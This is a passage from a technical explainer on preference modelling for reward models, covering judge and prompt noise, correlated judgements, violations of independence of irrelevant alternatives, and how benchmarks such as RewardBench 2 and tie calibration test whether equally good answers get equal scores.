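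The results suggest that much of the gain comes from imitating the graders. Anchors helped most on MultiPref, where the other models were far behind the graders. On HelpSteer2, the plain eight-billion-parameter Gaussian model was already ahead of both DeepSeek graders, and anchors changed its accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.6 points. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences where the graders are only 58 to 67 percent accurate, anchors changed the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Gaussian models by between −0.4 and +1.4 points.

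Some anchored models scored higher than their grader. The HelpSteer3 model with grades from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8 percent, two points above the grader and five above the plain Gaussian model. Combining two imperfect sources can produce such a gain even if s contributes nothing.

The low-quantile result is better evidence for the second output, because it compares the same model with and without s. It shows that the larger reward model tends to rate responses with a large s lower than r would suggest. It doesn't show whether people disagree about those responses. The proof concerns the share of judgements in which a response scores above a threshold, but the experiments took one score per response from one grader, so that share could only be zero or one. A network that could predict the grades perfectly would fit them best by shrinking s towards zero, so the grades support a large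 s mainly where the network predicts them poorly. A large s is therefore a useful warning that r may be wrong, but a doubtful measure of how much people would disagree about the response.

The common unit is also less certain than in the theory. If the Skywork model learned from comparisons alone, as most reward models do, the overall level of its scores on each prompt is arbitrary, so the same threshold may be easy to reach on one prompt and hard on another. The DeepSeek graders at least rated every response on the same scale.

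Several people could grade each response instead, so the variation would come from people. Five grades would be too few to estimate q₁ and q₂ for a single response, but the network could pool grades across similar responses.

### Noise that belongs to the judge

It is easier to estimate one noise level for each kind of judge than for each response, because a judge labels many pairs. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the margin by a number k that depends on facts about the judge, such as education or expertise:

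P(A beats B) = σ(k·d)

A judge with a large k nearly always picks the response with the higher reward, and one with k near zero picks at random. A judge with a negative k tends to pick the worse response.

Developers can calculate the ratio of two groups' k's from the groups' labels on the same pair. If 60 percent of novices and 80 percent of experts choose A, the log odds are 0.41 for novices and 1.39 for experts, so the experts' k is 3.4 times the novices', whatever the margin is. Developers can then check the model on another pair. If 70 percent of novices choose A there, about 95 percent of experts should.

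Comparisons can't determine the scale of k and the scale of the rewards separately, because doubling every k and halving every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun fix the scale by assuming that part of the formula for k is known. Fitting the rewards with k held fixed is a well-behaved problem, and so is fitting k with the rewards held fixed, but fitting both together is not. Their algorithm therefore alternates between fitting the rewards and fitting k.

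This model suits a pool of careful and careless annotators, but it doesn't fit the disagreement over the shipping forecast, whose admirers and critics may be equally careful. A negative k for the critics could account for their dislike of it, but the model would then predict that they also prefer the worse answer to every tax question.

Liu, Lu and Sun also recommend a cautious form of best-of-N, which picks the response with the highest lower confidence limit on its reward. This limit guards against error in estimating r from limited data, and it approaches r as the developers collect more. Scoring by a low quantile is similar, but it guards against the dispersion s, which describes how judgements vary and would remain even with unlimited data.

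### Noise that belongs to the prompt

Khorasani and colleagues give all responses to a prompt the same noise level, q, so that P(A beats B) = σ(d/q). This fits the observation that some prompts are unclear or hard to judge. The model can't identify the shipping forecast as the noisier toast, since both toasts share one q. By itself, it can't identify the noisy prompts either, because multiplying q and the rewards on a prompt by the same number leaves every win rate unchanged.

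They look for the missing unit in the grades that annotators give to their preferences. As in Llama 2, each grade becomes a margin m that the preferred response should reach, and the whole shortfall is divided by q:

loss = −log σ((d − m) / q)

Here d is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards in DPO. Increasing q does not change the target m, but it makes the loss less sensitive to the gap between d and m. When d equals m, the gradient of the loss with respect to d has magnitude 1/(2q).

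Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when known margins determine q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, and that we know the value of (d − m)/q for each pair. Add the first two values and subtract the third. The rewards cancel, which leaves

−(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC) / q

If every grade has a margin of 1, the bracket equals 1 and we can solve for q, but if the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the bracket is zero and q could take any value. In general, q is identifiable unless the margins behave like differences between fixed scores for the responses. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 pass this test. The proof also assumes that the values of (d − m)/q are known, but they can't be determined from annotators' grades.

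The grades carry some information. Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's answer in HelpSteer3 and looked at cases where the others all preferred the same response. The hidden answer agreed with them 96 percent of the time when their average preference was weak and 100 percent of the time when it was stronger. But a strong preference may reflect either a large margin or little noise, and this check doesn't separate the two.

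Khorasani and colleagues estimate q by pooling data across prompts. They split the prompts into five groups and train five trial policies, each on four of the groups, then use each policy to compute the margins for the group it has not seen. A small network learns to predict q from the prompt, between 0.5 and 2, and is frozen before they train the final policy. The network raises q where the trial policies fall short of the target margins. This may happen because annotators were unsure, but the researchers warn that it may also reflect errors in the trial policies. They prove that greater variation in response length can alone give a prompt a larger q, and they remove this effect by dividing each response's log ratio by its length.

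Unlike Fang and colleagues, they ran a control that isolates the effect of the noise level. Their full method, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, won 65.3 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. With q fixed at 1, it won 56.6 percent. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for answer length, learning q raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.8 to 21.6 percent.

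Without the division by length, the learned q added about one point for the larger model on both HelpSteer3 test sets, well within the margin of error. It added five to eight points for a model with one billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be luck.

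## What changes when judgements are correlated?

A Gaussian reward model with a separate variance for each response still assumes, like Thurstone's Case III, that a judge's reactions to two responses are uncorrelated. In practice they are often correlated, since a judge who enjoys one whimsical toast will probably enjoy another. This correlation changes the reward margin that a given vote share implies. Separate comparisons can also be correlated when one judge made them all or the same response appears in several, which changes how much evidence the votes provide.

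### Responses that please the same people

Thurstone's full law keeps the correlation ρ between a judge's two reactions:

P(A beats B) = Φ(d / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_As_B))

Suppose both dispersions are 1 and the true margin is 0.3. The better response wins 58 percent of the votes at a correlation of 0 and 75 percent at 0.9. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes gives margins of 0.34 and 1.09, so the fitted margin more than triples while the true margin stays at 0.3.

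Judgements are most strongly correlated when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose two toasts are identical except that one has a smoother last line. A judge's taste in toasts affects both equally and cancels out, so almost everybody picks the smoother version. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this near-unanimous vote gives the toasts very different scores, even though the difference in quality is small.

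Allowing correlation also solves Savage's puzzle of the bicycle and the pony, which Case III could not. Suppose the bicycle and the pony have the same mean, dispersions of 1 and no correlation, and a bell raises a bicycle's mean by 0.1. If the bicycles with and without the bell have a correlation of 0.998, the one with the bell beats the plain one 94 percent of the time but beats the pony only 53 percent of the time. The same numbers give the same result for a pony with a better saddle, compared with the plain pony and the bicycle.

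Allowing correlation undermines the estimates of dispersion. Suppose the shipping forecast has a dispersion of 2, two ordinary toasts each have a dispersion of 0.71, and nothing is correlated. Now suppose instead that all three have dispersions of 1.5 and the two toasts have a correlation of 0.78 with each other. In both cases, the difference between the forecast and either toast has a variance of 4.5, and the difference between the two toasts has a variance of 1. Choices depend only on these differences, so votes, rankings and tie rates cannot show whether the forecast is more contested than the toasts or the toasts are near-copies of each other. The earlier calculation recovered the forecast's dispersion from tie rates only by assuming zero correlation. Grades for single responses, such as those of Fang and colleagues, would distinguish the two cases because a grade does not depend on a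 second response.

### The red bus and the blue bus

With three or more options, correlation affects choices in ways that no set of margins can reproduce. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) retells an example that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1960. Half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two companies run equally popular red buses. When both red buses and a blue bus are waiting, about half of the passengers should still board the blue one.

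The logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two options, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward. People split evenly between any two of the buses, so all three buses get the same reward and the model predicts a third of the passengers for each. It therefore predicts that two thirds will ride on the two red buses, although only half prefer red.

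The error comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options never depends on which other options are available. IIA is the general form of the choice axiom that Davidson used for his tie model. According to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, the logit is the only random utility model with this property.

Gaussian utilities with correlation, known as the correlated probit model, avoid the error. If the three buses have equal means and dispersions, and the red buses have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with the blue one, then

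P(blue) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π

This gives 33 percent when ρ is 0, 45 percent when it is 0.9 and 50 percent when it is 1. The vote between any two of the buses is even throughout.

### When a better response gets a lower reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) gives language models perverse incentives. In their example, 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 percent prefer another, and people don't care which response of their preferred kind they get. When offered two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose each popular response 30 percent of the time and the other response 40 percent of the time. A logit model fitted to these choices gives the less popular kind a reward 0.29 higher. If people were instead offered one response of each kind, the fitted model would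 correctly put the popular kind 0.41 ahead.

Training lowers the reward of the popular kind when people choose it less often than its share of the menu, because that share is the probability the model would give it if all rewards were equal. In a menu of two with one response of each kind, the share is always half, so a majority is enough to prevent this. In larger menus, the share depends on the reference policy that wrote the responses. If the policy writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time, that kind fills 66 percent of the places, on average, in menus of four that contain both kinds, so a 60 percent majority is too small. A reference policy that already favours what most people want can therefore lead to a reward model that favours the less popular kind.

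Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The GPT-3.5 answers were usually shorter and the GPT-4 answers more informative. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the judges, instructing it to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. A second reward model, trained on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, did worse than guessing. This follows from the rule, because the judges chose GPT-4 answers about 70 percent of the time but those answers made up 75 percent of each menu. The experiment used one prompt and simulated judges, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often developers would encounter it.

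Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice from a menu into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. Recording only that the chosen response beat each rejected one does not help in their three-response example. In 100 choices, each popular response beats the unpopular one 30 times and loses to it 40 times. When a judge picks one popular response, the data omit that judge's preference for the other popular response over the unpopular one. A full ranking includes that preference, and all the pairs from full rankings give the correct 60–40 vote in favour of each popular response. The InstructGPT team collected rankings and so avoided this problem.

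Some training methods go wrong even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the mix of views in a population, treats the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. A 60–40 vote then makes each popular response 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are 10 ways to phrase the popular view and 100 ways to phrase the other, only 13 percent of the policy's responses express the popular view. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways.

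Standard RLHF and DPO avoid this problem because they multiply the reference odds. If ten near-copies share the probability that one response used to have, and all get the same reward, their total probability stays the same.

### Near-copies in pairwise data

Near-copies can still change the rewards that a model learns from pairs. When judges have different tastes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for reward models and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows for DPO. A response's Borda count depends on its opponents. In the earlier example of three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the plain answer got the highest reward because everyone preferred it to the rambling one. If we add three copies of the plain answer and compare every pair equally often, three fifths of each plain answer's comparisons are against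 its own copies, where it wins only half the time. Its average vote share falls from 70 to 58 percent, and the technical answer, still at 60 percent, moves into first place even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the one the majority preferred. When the researchers added a third, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the other original option. They also call this a failure of IIA, but they use the voting-theory definition, under which adding an option should not reverse the order of the others. The researchers propose a maximal lottery, which is a mix of responses that no other response would beat, on average, in a majority vote. In the simulation, it kept its probability on the majority's choice with and without the third option.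 Adding exact copies of a response to a maximal lottery only splits that response's probability among them. But a maximal lottery doesn't account for how strongly people feel, and it needs majority votes between responses rather than a single score for each.

### Why three responses reveal what two cannot

If correlations matter, can a reward model learn them? Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that it can't do so from pairwise votes. For any three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit a given set of win rates exactly. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two dispersions.)

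With more than two responses, win rates alone cannot determine both the means and the variances of the utility differences, because there are more unknowns than win rates. For n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates. The unknowns are n(n − 1)/2 variances, one for each pair, and n − 1 margins between the means. Fixing the unit removes one unknown, which leaves n − 2 more unknowns than win rates. One can therefore move a mean slightly and adjust the variance for each affected pair to keep every win rate the same. If all the means are equal, every win rate is one half, whatever the covariances are.

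Asking people to choose the best of three supplies the missing information. If we plot the utility of A minus that of B on one axis and the utility of B minus that of C on the other, judgements form an oval cloud. Each pair of responses corresponds to a line through the origin, and the three lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each way to rank A, B and C. A pairwise vote measures only how much of the cloud lies on each side of one line, while rankings measure how much lies in each slice, which gives five independent numbers for the four unknowns in the cloud's position and shape.

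To recover the unknowns, the proof first stretches the plane so that the cloud becomes round, which changes the angles between the lines. The pairwise votes determine the distance from the centre of the cloud to each line. Given these distances, the share of the cloud between two lines determines the angle between them. The angles then determine how much stretching was needed, and therefore the cloud's original shape. For more than three responses, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues join triples that share two responses, because the spread of the shared pair must be the same in both.

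Judges need not rank all three responses, because best-of-three choices and pairwise votes are enough to work out the chance of each order. The chance of the order A, B, C equals the chance that B beats C in a pair minus the chance that B is the best of all three. However, many different answers cannot be distinguished by any choices, including the two accounts of the shipping forecast. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues pick one by requiring the utilities in each judgement to add up to zero.

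They also give a method whose data needs grow roughly as n²/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any mean or covariance, and prove that no method can do much better. For 100 responses and an error of 0.1, that is a million rankings before constant factors. The constant in their guarantee includes 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the chance of the rarest ordering in any triple. A triple has six orderings, so γ is at most one sixth and this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee therefore describes how the requirement grows, but it doesn't give developers a useful estimate of how many rankings to collect.

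### Films, jokes and sushi

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the idea by showing a model how a person ranked four items and asking which of two others the person would prefer. In simulations, they knew the true means and covariances. These are the median accuracies:

| Means | Covariances between items | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
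| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Random | None | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Random | All +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |

The probit trained on pairs did well in the last row, so pairwise votes can narrow down the covariances when the means differ, though they never determine the covariances exactly. In the fourth row, this probit did worse than the logit because it estimated correlations that did not exist.

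The real data came from people's ratings or rankings of films, jokes and sushi. Training the probit on triples instead of pairs raised its accuracy by one to five points in each of 16 tests. It then matched the logit, to the nearest point, in 14 tests, beat it by two points in one and trailed it by one point in the other. The probit trained on pairs was less accurate than the logit in all 16. On this evidence, adding correlations to a model trained on pairs is worse than ignoring them, and training on triples mostly just recovers the lost accuracy. The researchers think the gain over the logit was small because large differences in the items' average popularity predict most choices without any correlations.

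Correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. When a restaurant could offer only one sushi, every model picked fatty tuna. When it could offer two, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The probit model trained on triples picked sea urchin and one of the tunas. Sea urchin is divisive, and people who dislike tuna tend to like it, so more customers find their favourite on the menu.

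The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that offers two drafts, although none of these items is a language model's response. Suppose the drafts are equally good on average and each have a dispersion of 1. A user who picks the better one gains 0.56 over a single draft if the two are uncorrelated, but only 0.18 if their correlation is 0.9. For a chatbot that gives one answer, correlations matter mainly because they distort the estimated means.

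### Divided tastes and a third option

Comparing three responses at once can also reveal disagreement that can't be seen in pairwise comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) imagine a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

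Suppose judges see a short, a medium and a long answer. Each step up in length adds 3 to the reward for half the judges and subtracts 3 for the other half. All three pairwise votes are 50–50. When judges choose from all three answers, the medium one gets 5 percent of the choices, because it is hardly anyone's favourite. If nobody cared about length, the pairwise votes would still be 50–50, but the medium answer would get a third of the choices.

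Chidambaram and colleagues show that asking each person to choose once among three responses is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, given an unlimited number of people. The result, which they take from econometrics, assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the responses vary enough in those features. Reward models for language models have to learn their features, so the theorem is encouraging but doesn't prove that the distribution can be identified in that case.

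It also doesn't show that the tastes belong to particular people. If every judge switched at random between wanting long and short answers, the choices would be the same. Developers still need to question people twice, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, to find out whether a disagreement lasts.

### Correlated chatbots

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) combines ties and correlations in one model. It analyses 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs of chatbots, and 20.4 percent of the votes were ties. The model's means and correlations describe whole chatbots instead of single responses.

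A separate covariance for every pair would be far too many parameters, so they adopted a factor model, an idea they trace to work by Takane in 1989. Each chatbot i has a noise level of its own, D_i, and a short list of numbers, λ_i, for how strongly it responds to a few hidden factors. A factor might be something like a taste for detailed answers, though the method does not name them. The difference between two chatbots then has variance

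D_i + D_j + |λ_i − λ_j|²

so chatbots with similar lists have less noisy comparisons. Ameli and colleagues also replaced the single tie parameter with one for each pair, built from a few numbers per chatbot. These are the errors in the predicted vote counts for versions of the Rao-Kupper model. The two columns cover different votes, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Tie parameters | Dispersions and correlations | Error on training votes | Error on held-out votes |
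|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | Equal, none | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| One for all pairs | Unequal, three factors | 75.6 | 52.6 |
| Ten per chatbot | Equal, none | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Ten per chatbot | Unequal, none | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| Ten per chatbot | Unequal, three factors | 21.1 | 32.0 |
| Twenty per chatbot | Unequal, three factors | 17.9 | 55.8 |

Nearly all the improvement on held-out votes came from the flexible tie parameters. Adding correlations made the model fit its training votes much better but hardly improved its predictions, and with twenty tie parameters per chatbot the model clearly overfit. The rankings also varied little between models. Any two of the 30 versions Ameli and colleagues tried ranked at least 98 percent of chatbot pairs in the same order.

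The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as in a Gaussian reward model trained on comparisons. The covariances are arbitrary too, because one can choose any number v_i for each chatbot and add v_i + v_j to each entry (i, j) of the covariance matrix without changing the predictions, as long as the result is still a valid covariance matrix. Ameli and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the covariances and rely on the variances of the differences, which they describe as unique. These variances are unique for a given set of covariances, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' theorem implies that win rates alone do not determine them. The missing information has to come from the factor model's assumption that a few factors explain all the correlations.

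Ties were useful in the earlier calculations, but here they don't show how noisy the comparisons are. Ameli and colleagues divide each margin by the standard deviation of the difference before applying the threshold. For a given tie parameter, two equally good chatbots therefore tie equally often however noisy their comparisons are. Ties can provide information about noise only if the threshold is in units of reward.

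### Ten thousand labels from fifty people

All of these methods for fitting votes can also produce overconfident estimates, because comparisons by the same judge are not independent. Suppose 50 annotators label 200 pairs each, and developers want to know how often people prefer the longer response. Annotators choose it 60 percent of the time overall, but their tastes differ, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

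If the 10,000 labels were independent, the standard error of the 60 percent figure would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or 0.5 points. Differences between the annotators' tastes add a variance of 0.15²/50, which raises the standard error to 2.2 points. A 95 percent confidence interval should therefore run from about 56 to 64 percent instead of 59 to 61. The 10,000 labels give about the same precision as 509 labels from 509 different people. Collecting more labels from the same 50 annotators would barely help, because the standard error could not drop below 2.1 points.

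Correlated judgements affect any method that uses a confidence limit, such as the cautious best-of-N selection that Liu, Lu and Sun recommend. If developers treat the labels as independent, the limit will be too close to the estimate and the selection will be less cautious than they intended. A simple remedy is to resample whole annotators, with all of their labels, and see how much the fitted rewards change. Developers should also keep some annotators out of the training data. Otherwise, a good test score may only show that the model has learned the tastes of the annotators it was trained on.

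Comparisons that share a response are also correlated. Suppose three responses are equally good on average, and a judge's opinion of each stays the same from one comparison to the next. If the judge prefers A to B, the chance that they also prefer A to C is two thirds instead of one half, because A is probably a response they like. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling such comparisons into the training data as separate examples made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together.

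The correlation between comparisons is also informative. If the same person compares A with B, B with C and A with C, and their opinions don't change, the three answers form a ranking, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' method requires.

Chidambaram and colleagues use correlations between each annotator's labels to group annotators by taste. Their method, EM-DPO, assumes a small number of types and trains a separate policy for each. It alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and retraining the policies with those probabilities as weights. For example, suppose two types are equally common, and on each pair one type picks A 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. A single label gives odds of only 3 to 1 that the annotator belongs to one type rather than the other. If an annotator makes the first type's usual choice on eight pairs out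 of ten, the odds that they belong to that type are 729 to 1. The method requires annotator identifiers, so developers cannot use it on datasets that omit them.

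## How can one test whether a reward model scores equally good answers equally?

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Problems with ties and indifference may not show up in this figure at all, because test sets consist mostly of pairs with a clear winner and accuracy depends only on which score is higher, however small the difference.

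Benchmark designers deliberately choose pairs in which one answer is clearly better, because errors on debatable pairs are weak evidence about a model's quality. One part of *RewardBench* (2024) pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo, which had a win rate of 97.7 percent, with responses from Alpaca 7B, which had 26.5 percent. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge research ideas. One part of the test pairs accepted papers with rejected ones only if their average reviewer scores differ by at least half a point, and another part requires one paper to have at least twice the citation rate of the other.

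Such a test set would never include the two greetings. If it did, accuracy could not score them, since neither choice is correct. Accuracy also could not distinguish a model that scores one greeting 0.001 higher than the other from a model that scores it 5 higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy for the first model multiplies the reference odds of that greeting over the other by 1.01, and the optimal policy for the second multiplies them by e^50.

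### Prompts with many right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether a reward model scores equally good answers equally. Five of the benchmark's six parts measure accuracy on prompts with one correct response and three wrong ones. The sixth, called Ties, has 102 handmade prompts with several correct answers each. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

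The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. One is whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer. The other is whether the gap between the correct and the wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones, from the highest-scored to the lowest. Here are invented scores from three models, with the gap measured from the lowest correct answer to the highest wrong one:

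| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Violet | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 3.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Model 1 passes both checks, Model 2 passes only the first, and Model 3 fails both because it scores brown above violet. Models 1 and 2 would both have a pairwise accuracy of 100 percent, even though Model 2's score gap between red and violet is seven times its gap between violet and brown. Malik and colleagues want the reward model to push the policy more strongly towards correct answers than towards one favourite among them, because favouring one would make the policy's answers less varied.

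Both checks compare score differences within one prompt, so they don't depend on the scores' arbitrary constant or unit. For the same reason, they don't limit how large the spread can be in absolute terms. Model 1 passes both easily, but when β is 0.1, its score difference of 0.4 between red and violet still multiplies the reference odds by 55.

These are some of the results. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

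| Evaluator | Average of all six parts | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 67.7 |

On Ties, the model with the best average scores more than nine points below the top model. With 102 prompts, a score near 80 has a standard error of up to four points, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

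Malik and colleagues trained their own models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the largest still scored 88.3 on Ties, so a reward model doesn't need a tie-aware loss to do well on this test. The training data and the starting model made a large difference. The best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both. With both datasets, a reward model built on the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, and one built on the Instruct version scored 76.4. Nobody has shown why, but perhaps a model that can identify more colours of the rainbow is less likely to score them by how familiar they sound.

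Ties scores were only weakly related to how well a reward model picked the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which don't require a model to score equally good answers equally. Best-of-N selection could hardly detect this ability, because an arbitrary preference between two correct answers doesn't affect the result's score when both would get full marks.

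*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the subset because its evaluation requires one right response per prompt. The subset also covers only answers that are equal because they are all correct. Two retirement toasts can be equally good with no fact to check, so testing on them requires judges who rated them equal.

### A threshold for calling a tie

In machine translation research, expert translators mark the errors in each translation, and two translations with the same errors, or none, get the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that 53 percent of the pairs in an English-German test set were tied, mostly because both translations were free of errors. The paper examines which automatic metrics agree best with the experts. These metrics give each translation a score, as a reward model would.

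The older statistics handled ties badly. One counted a tie by the metric as a mistake and ignored pairs that the experts had tied, so randomly breaking the ties of a metric that often ties can greatly improve its result. Another is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and organisers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore get a better result by giving tied scores on the sentences whose translations it ranked least accurately. A metric based on GPT-4 came first of 18 under the second statistic and fifteenth under the first.

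Deutsch and colleagues replaced both with an accuracy that includes ties:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + pairs correctly called ties) / all pairs

Most trained metrics return long decimals and almost never produce an exact tie. Tie calibration solves this problem by trying each score difference in the test set as a threshold ε and keeping the ε that gives the highest accuracy when every smaller difference counts as a tie.

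Calibration can reverse the ranking of two evaluators. In this invented example, people preferred the first response in three pairs and called three others ties. Each number is the first response's score minus the second's.

| Pair | People's verdict | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First is better | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | First is better | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | First is better | 0.9 | −0.3 |
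| 4 | Tie | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Tie | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| 6 | Tie | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy on pairs 1–3 | | 100% | 67% |
| Accuracy on all pairs, no threshold | | 50% | 33% |
| Accuracy on all pairs, best threshold | | 50% | 83% |

Evaluator X is more accurate than Evaluator Y on the clear pairs, and also on all six pairs if only equal scores count as ties. But X's scores differ as much on tied pairs as on clear ones, so no threshold for calling a tie improves its accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, Y judges every pair correctly except pair 3.

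On the real English-German data, the best metric reached 60.5 percent accuracy after calibration, and the GPT-4 metric came sixth. A dummy metric that called every pair a tie reached 53.4 percent. When ties are this common, an evaluator can get most of the accuracy by always calling a tie, so it helps to report accuracy separately for pairs that people called ties and pairs where they chose a winner.

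Tie calibration would suit reward models because it compares only responses to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in their scores cancels. It would also set the threshold from data, whereas Chen and colleagues based theirs on an assumed tie rate.

Using one ε for all prompts assumes that a unit of reward means the same on each prompt, which comparisons cannot guarantee for a Gaussian reward model. A threshold also may not carry over to new data. Deutsch and colleagues found that thresholds fitted on 2021 data worked well for English-German translations from 2022 but not for Chinese-English ones, possibly because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23 to 41 percent. They therefore fit ε on the test set itself. The resulting ties need not be transitive, as in Luce's coffee example.

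Calibration tests whether an evaluator's scores are closer together on tied pairs than on clear ones, but RLHF trains on the raw scores. If the best threshold is 2, a difference of 1.9 counts as a tie in the test, but when β is 0.1 it still multiplies the policy's odds of giving the higher-scored answer rather than the other by about 180 million.

### How often evaluators tie

A simpler test would be to count an evaluator's ties, as Xin and colleagues did for 21 evaluators that score one research idea at a time. Language models that had to give whole-number ratings often gave both ideas in a pair the same score, with tie rates frequently above 40 to 60 percent. The two reward models that Xin and colleagues trained, which return decimals, tied on about 1 percent of pairs or fewer. The translation metrics show the same pattern. Deutsch and colleagues report tie rates of 47 to 70 percent for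 the GPT-4 metric and at most 1.3 percent for two trained metrics that return decimals.

Xin and colleagues treat a lower tie rate as better. That is reasonable for their test, in which every pair has a winner, but it would be wrong for a set that included the greetings. A low tie rate also doesn't show that the differences in score are meaningful. One of Skywork's reward models, which returns decimals, picked the better idea in 50.4 percent of the pairs based on peer review, which is about chance.

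A high tie rate is just as ambiguous. A judge may rate two ideas 7 because they are equally good or because the scale is too coarse to show the difference. Rounding can also separate close scores and tie more distant ones, since 6.4 and 6.6 become 6 and 7 while 6.6 and 7.4 both become 7. The format of the test also affects how many ties are visible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 evaluators on RewardBench 2, records partial credit for ties in only about 2 percent of its entries, and that credit does not reflect ties between wrong responses.

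Accuracy is not a sufficient test either, because it usually counts a tie as half a point. Suppose one judge ties on half of the pairs and is right on three quarters of the rest, while another never ties and is right on 62.5 percent. Both score 62.5 percent, but the first picks the wrong response in 12.5 percent of pairs and the second in 37.5 percent. Developers who can send tied pairs to a person would much prefer the first.

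### Comparing margins with vote shares

When several people have voted on each pair, developers can test the size of the margin directly. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of d predicts that a share q = σ(d) of the votes will go to A. Two standard measures compare this prediction with the votes. The Brier score is the squared error, (1 − q)² for each vote for A and q² for each vote for B. Cross-entropy is the ordinary training loss, −log q for a vote for A and −log(1 − q) for a vote for B. If the true share is p, the averages are

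Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

cross-entropy = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

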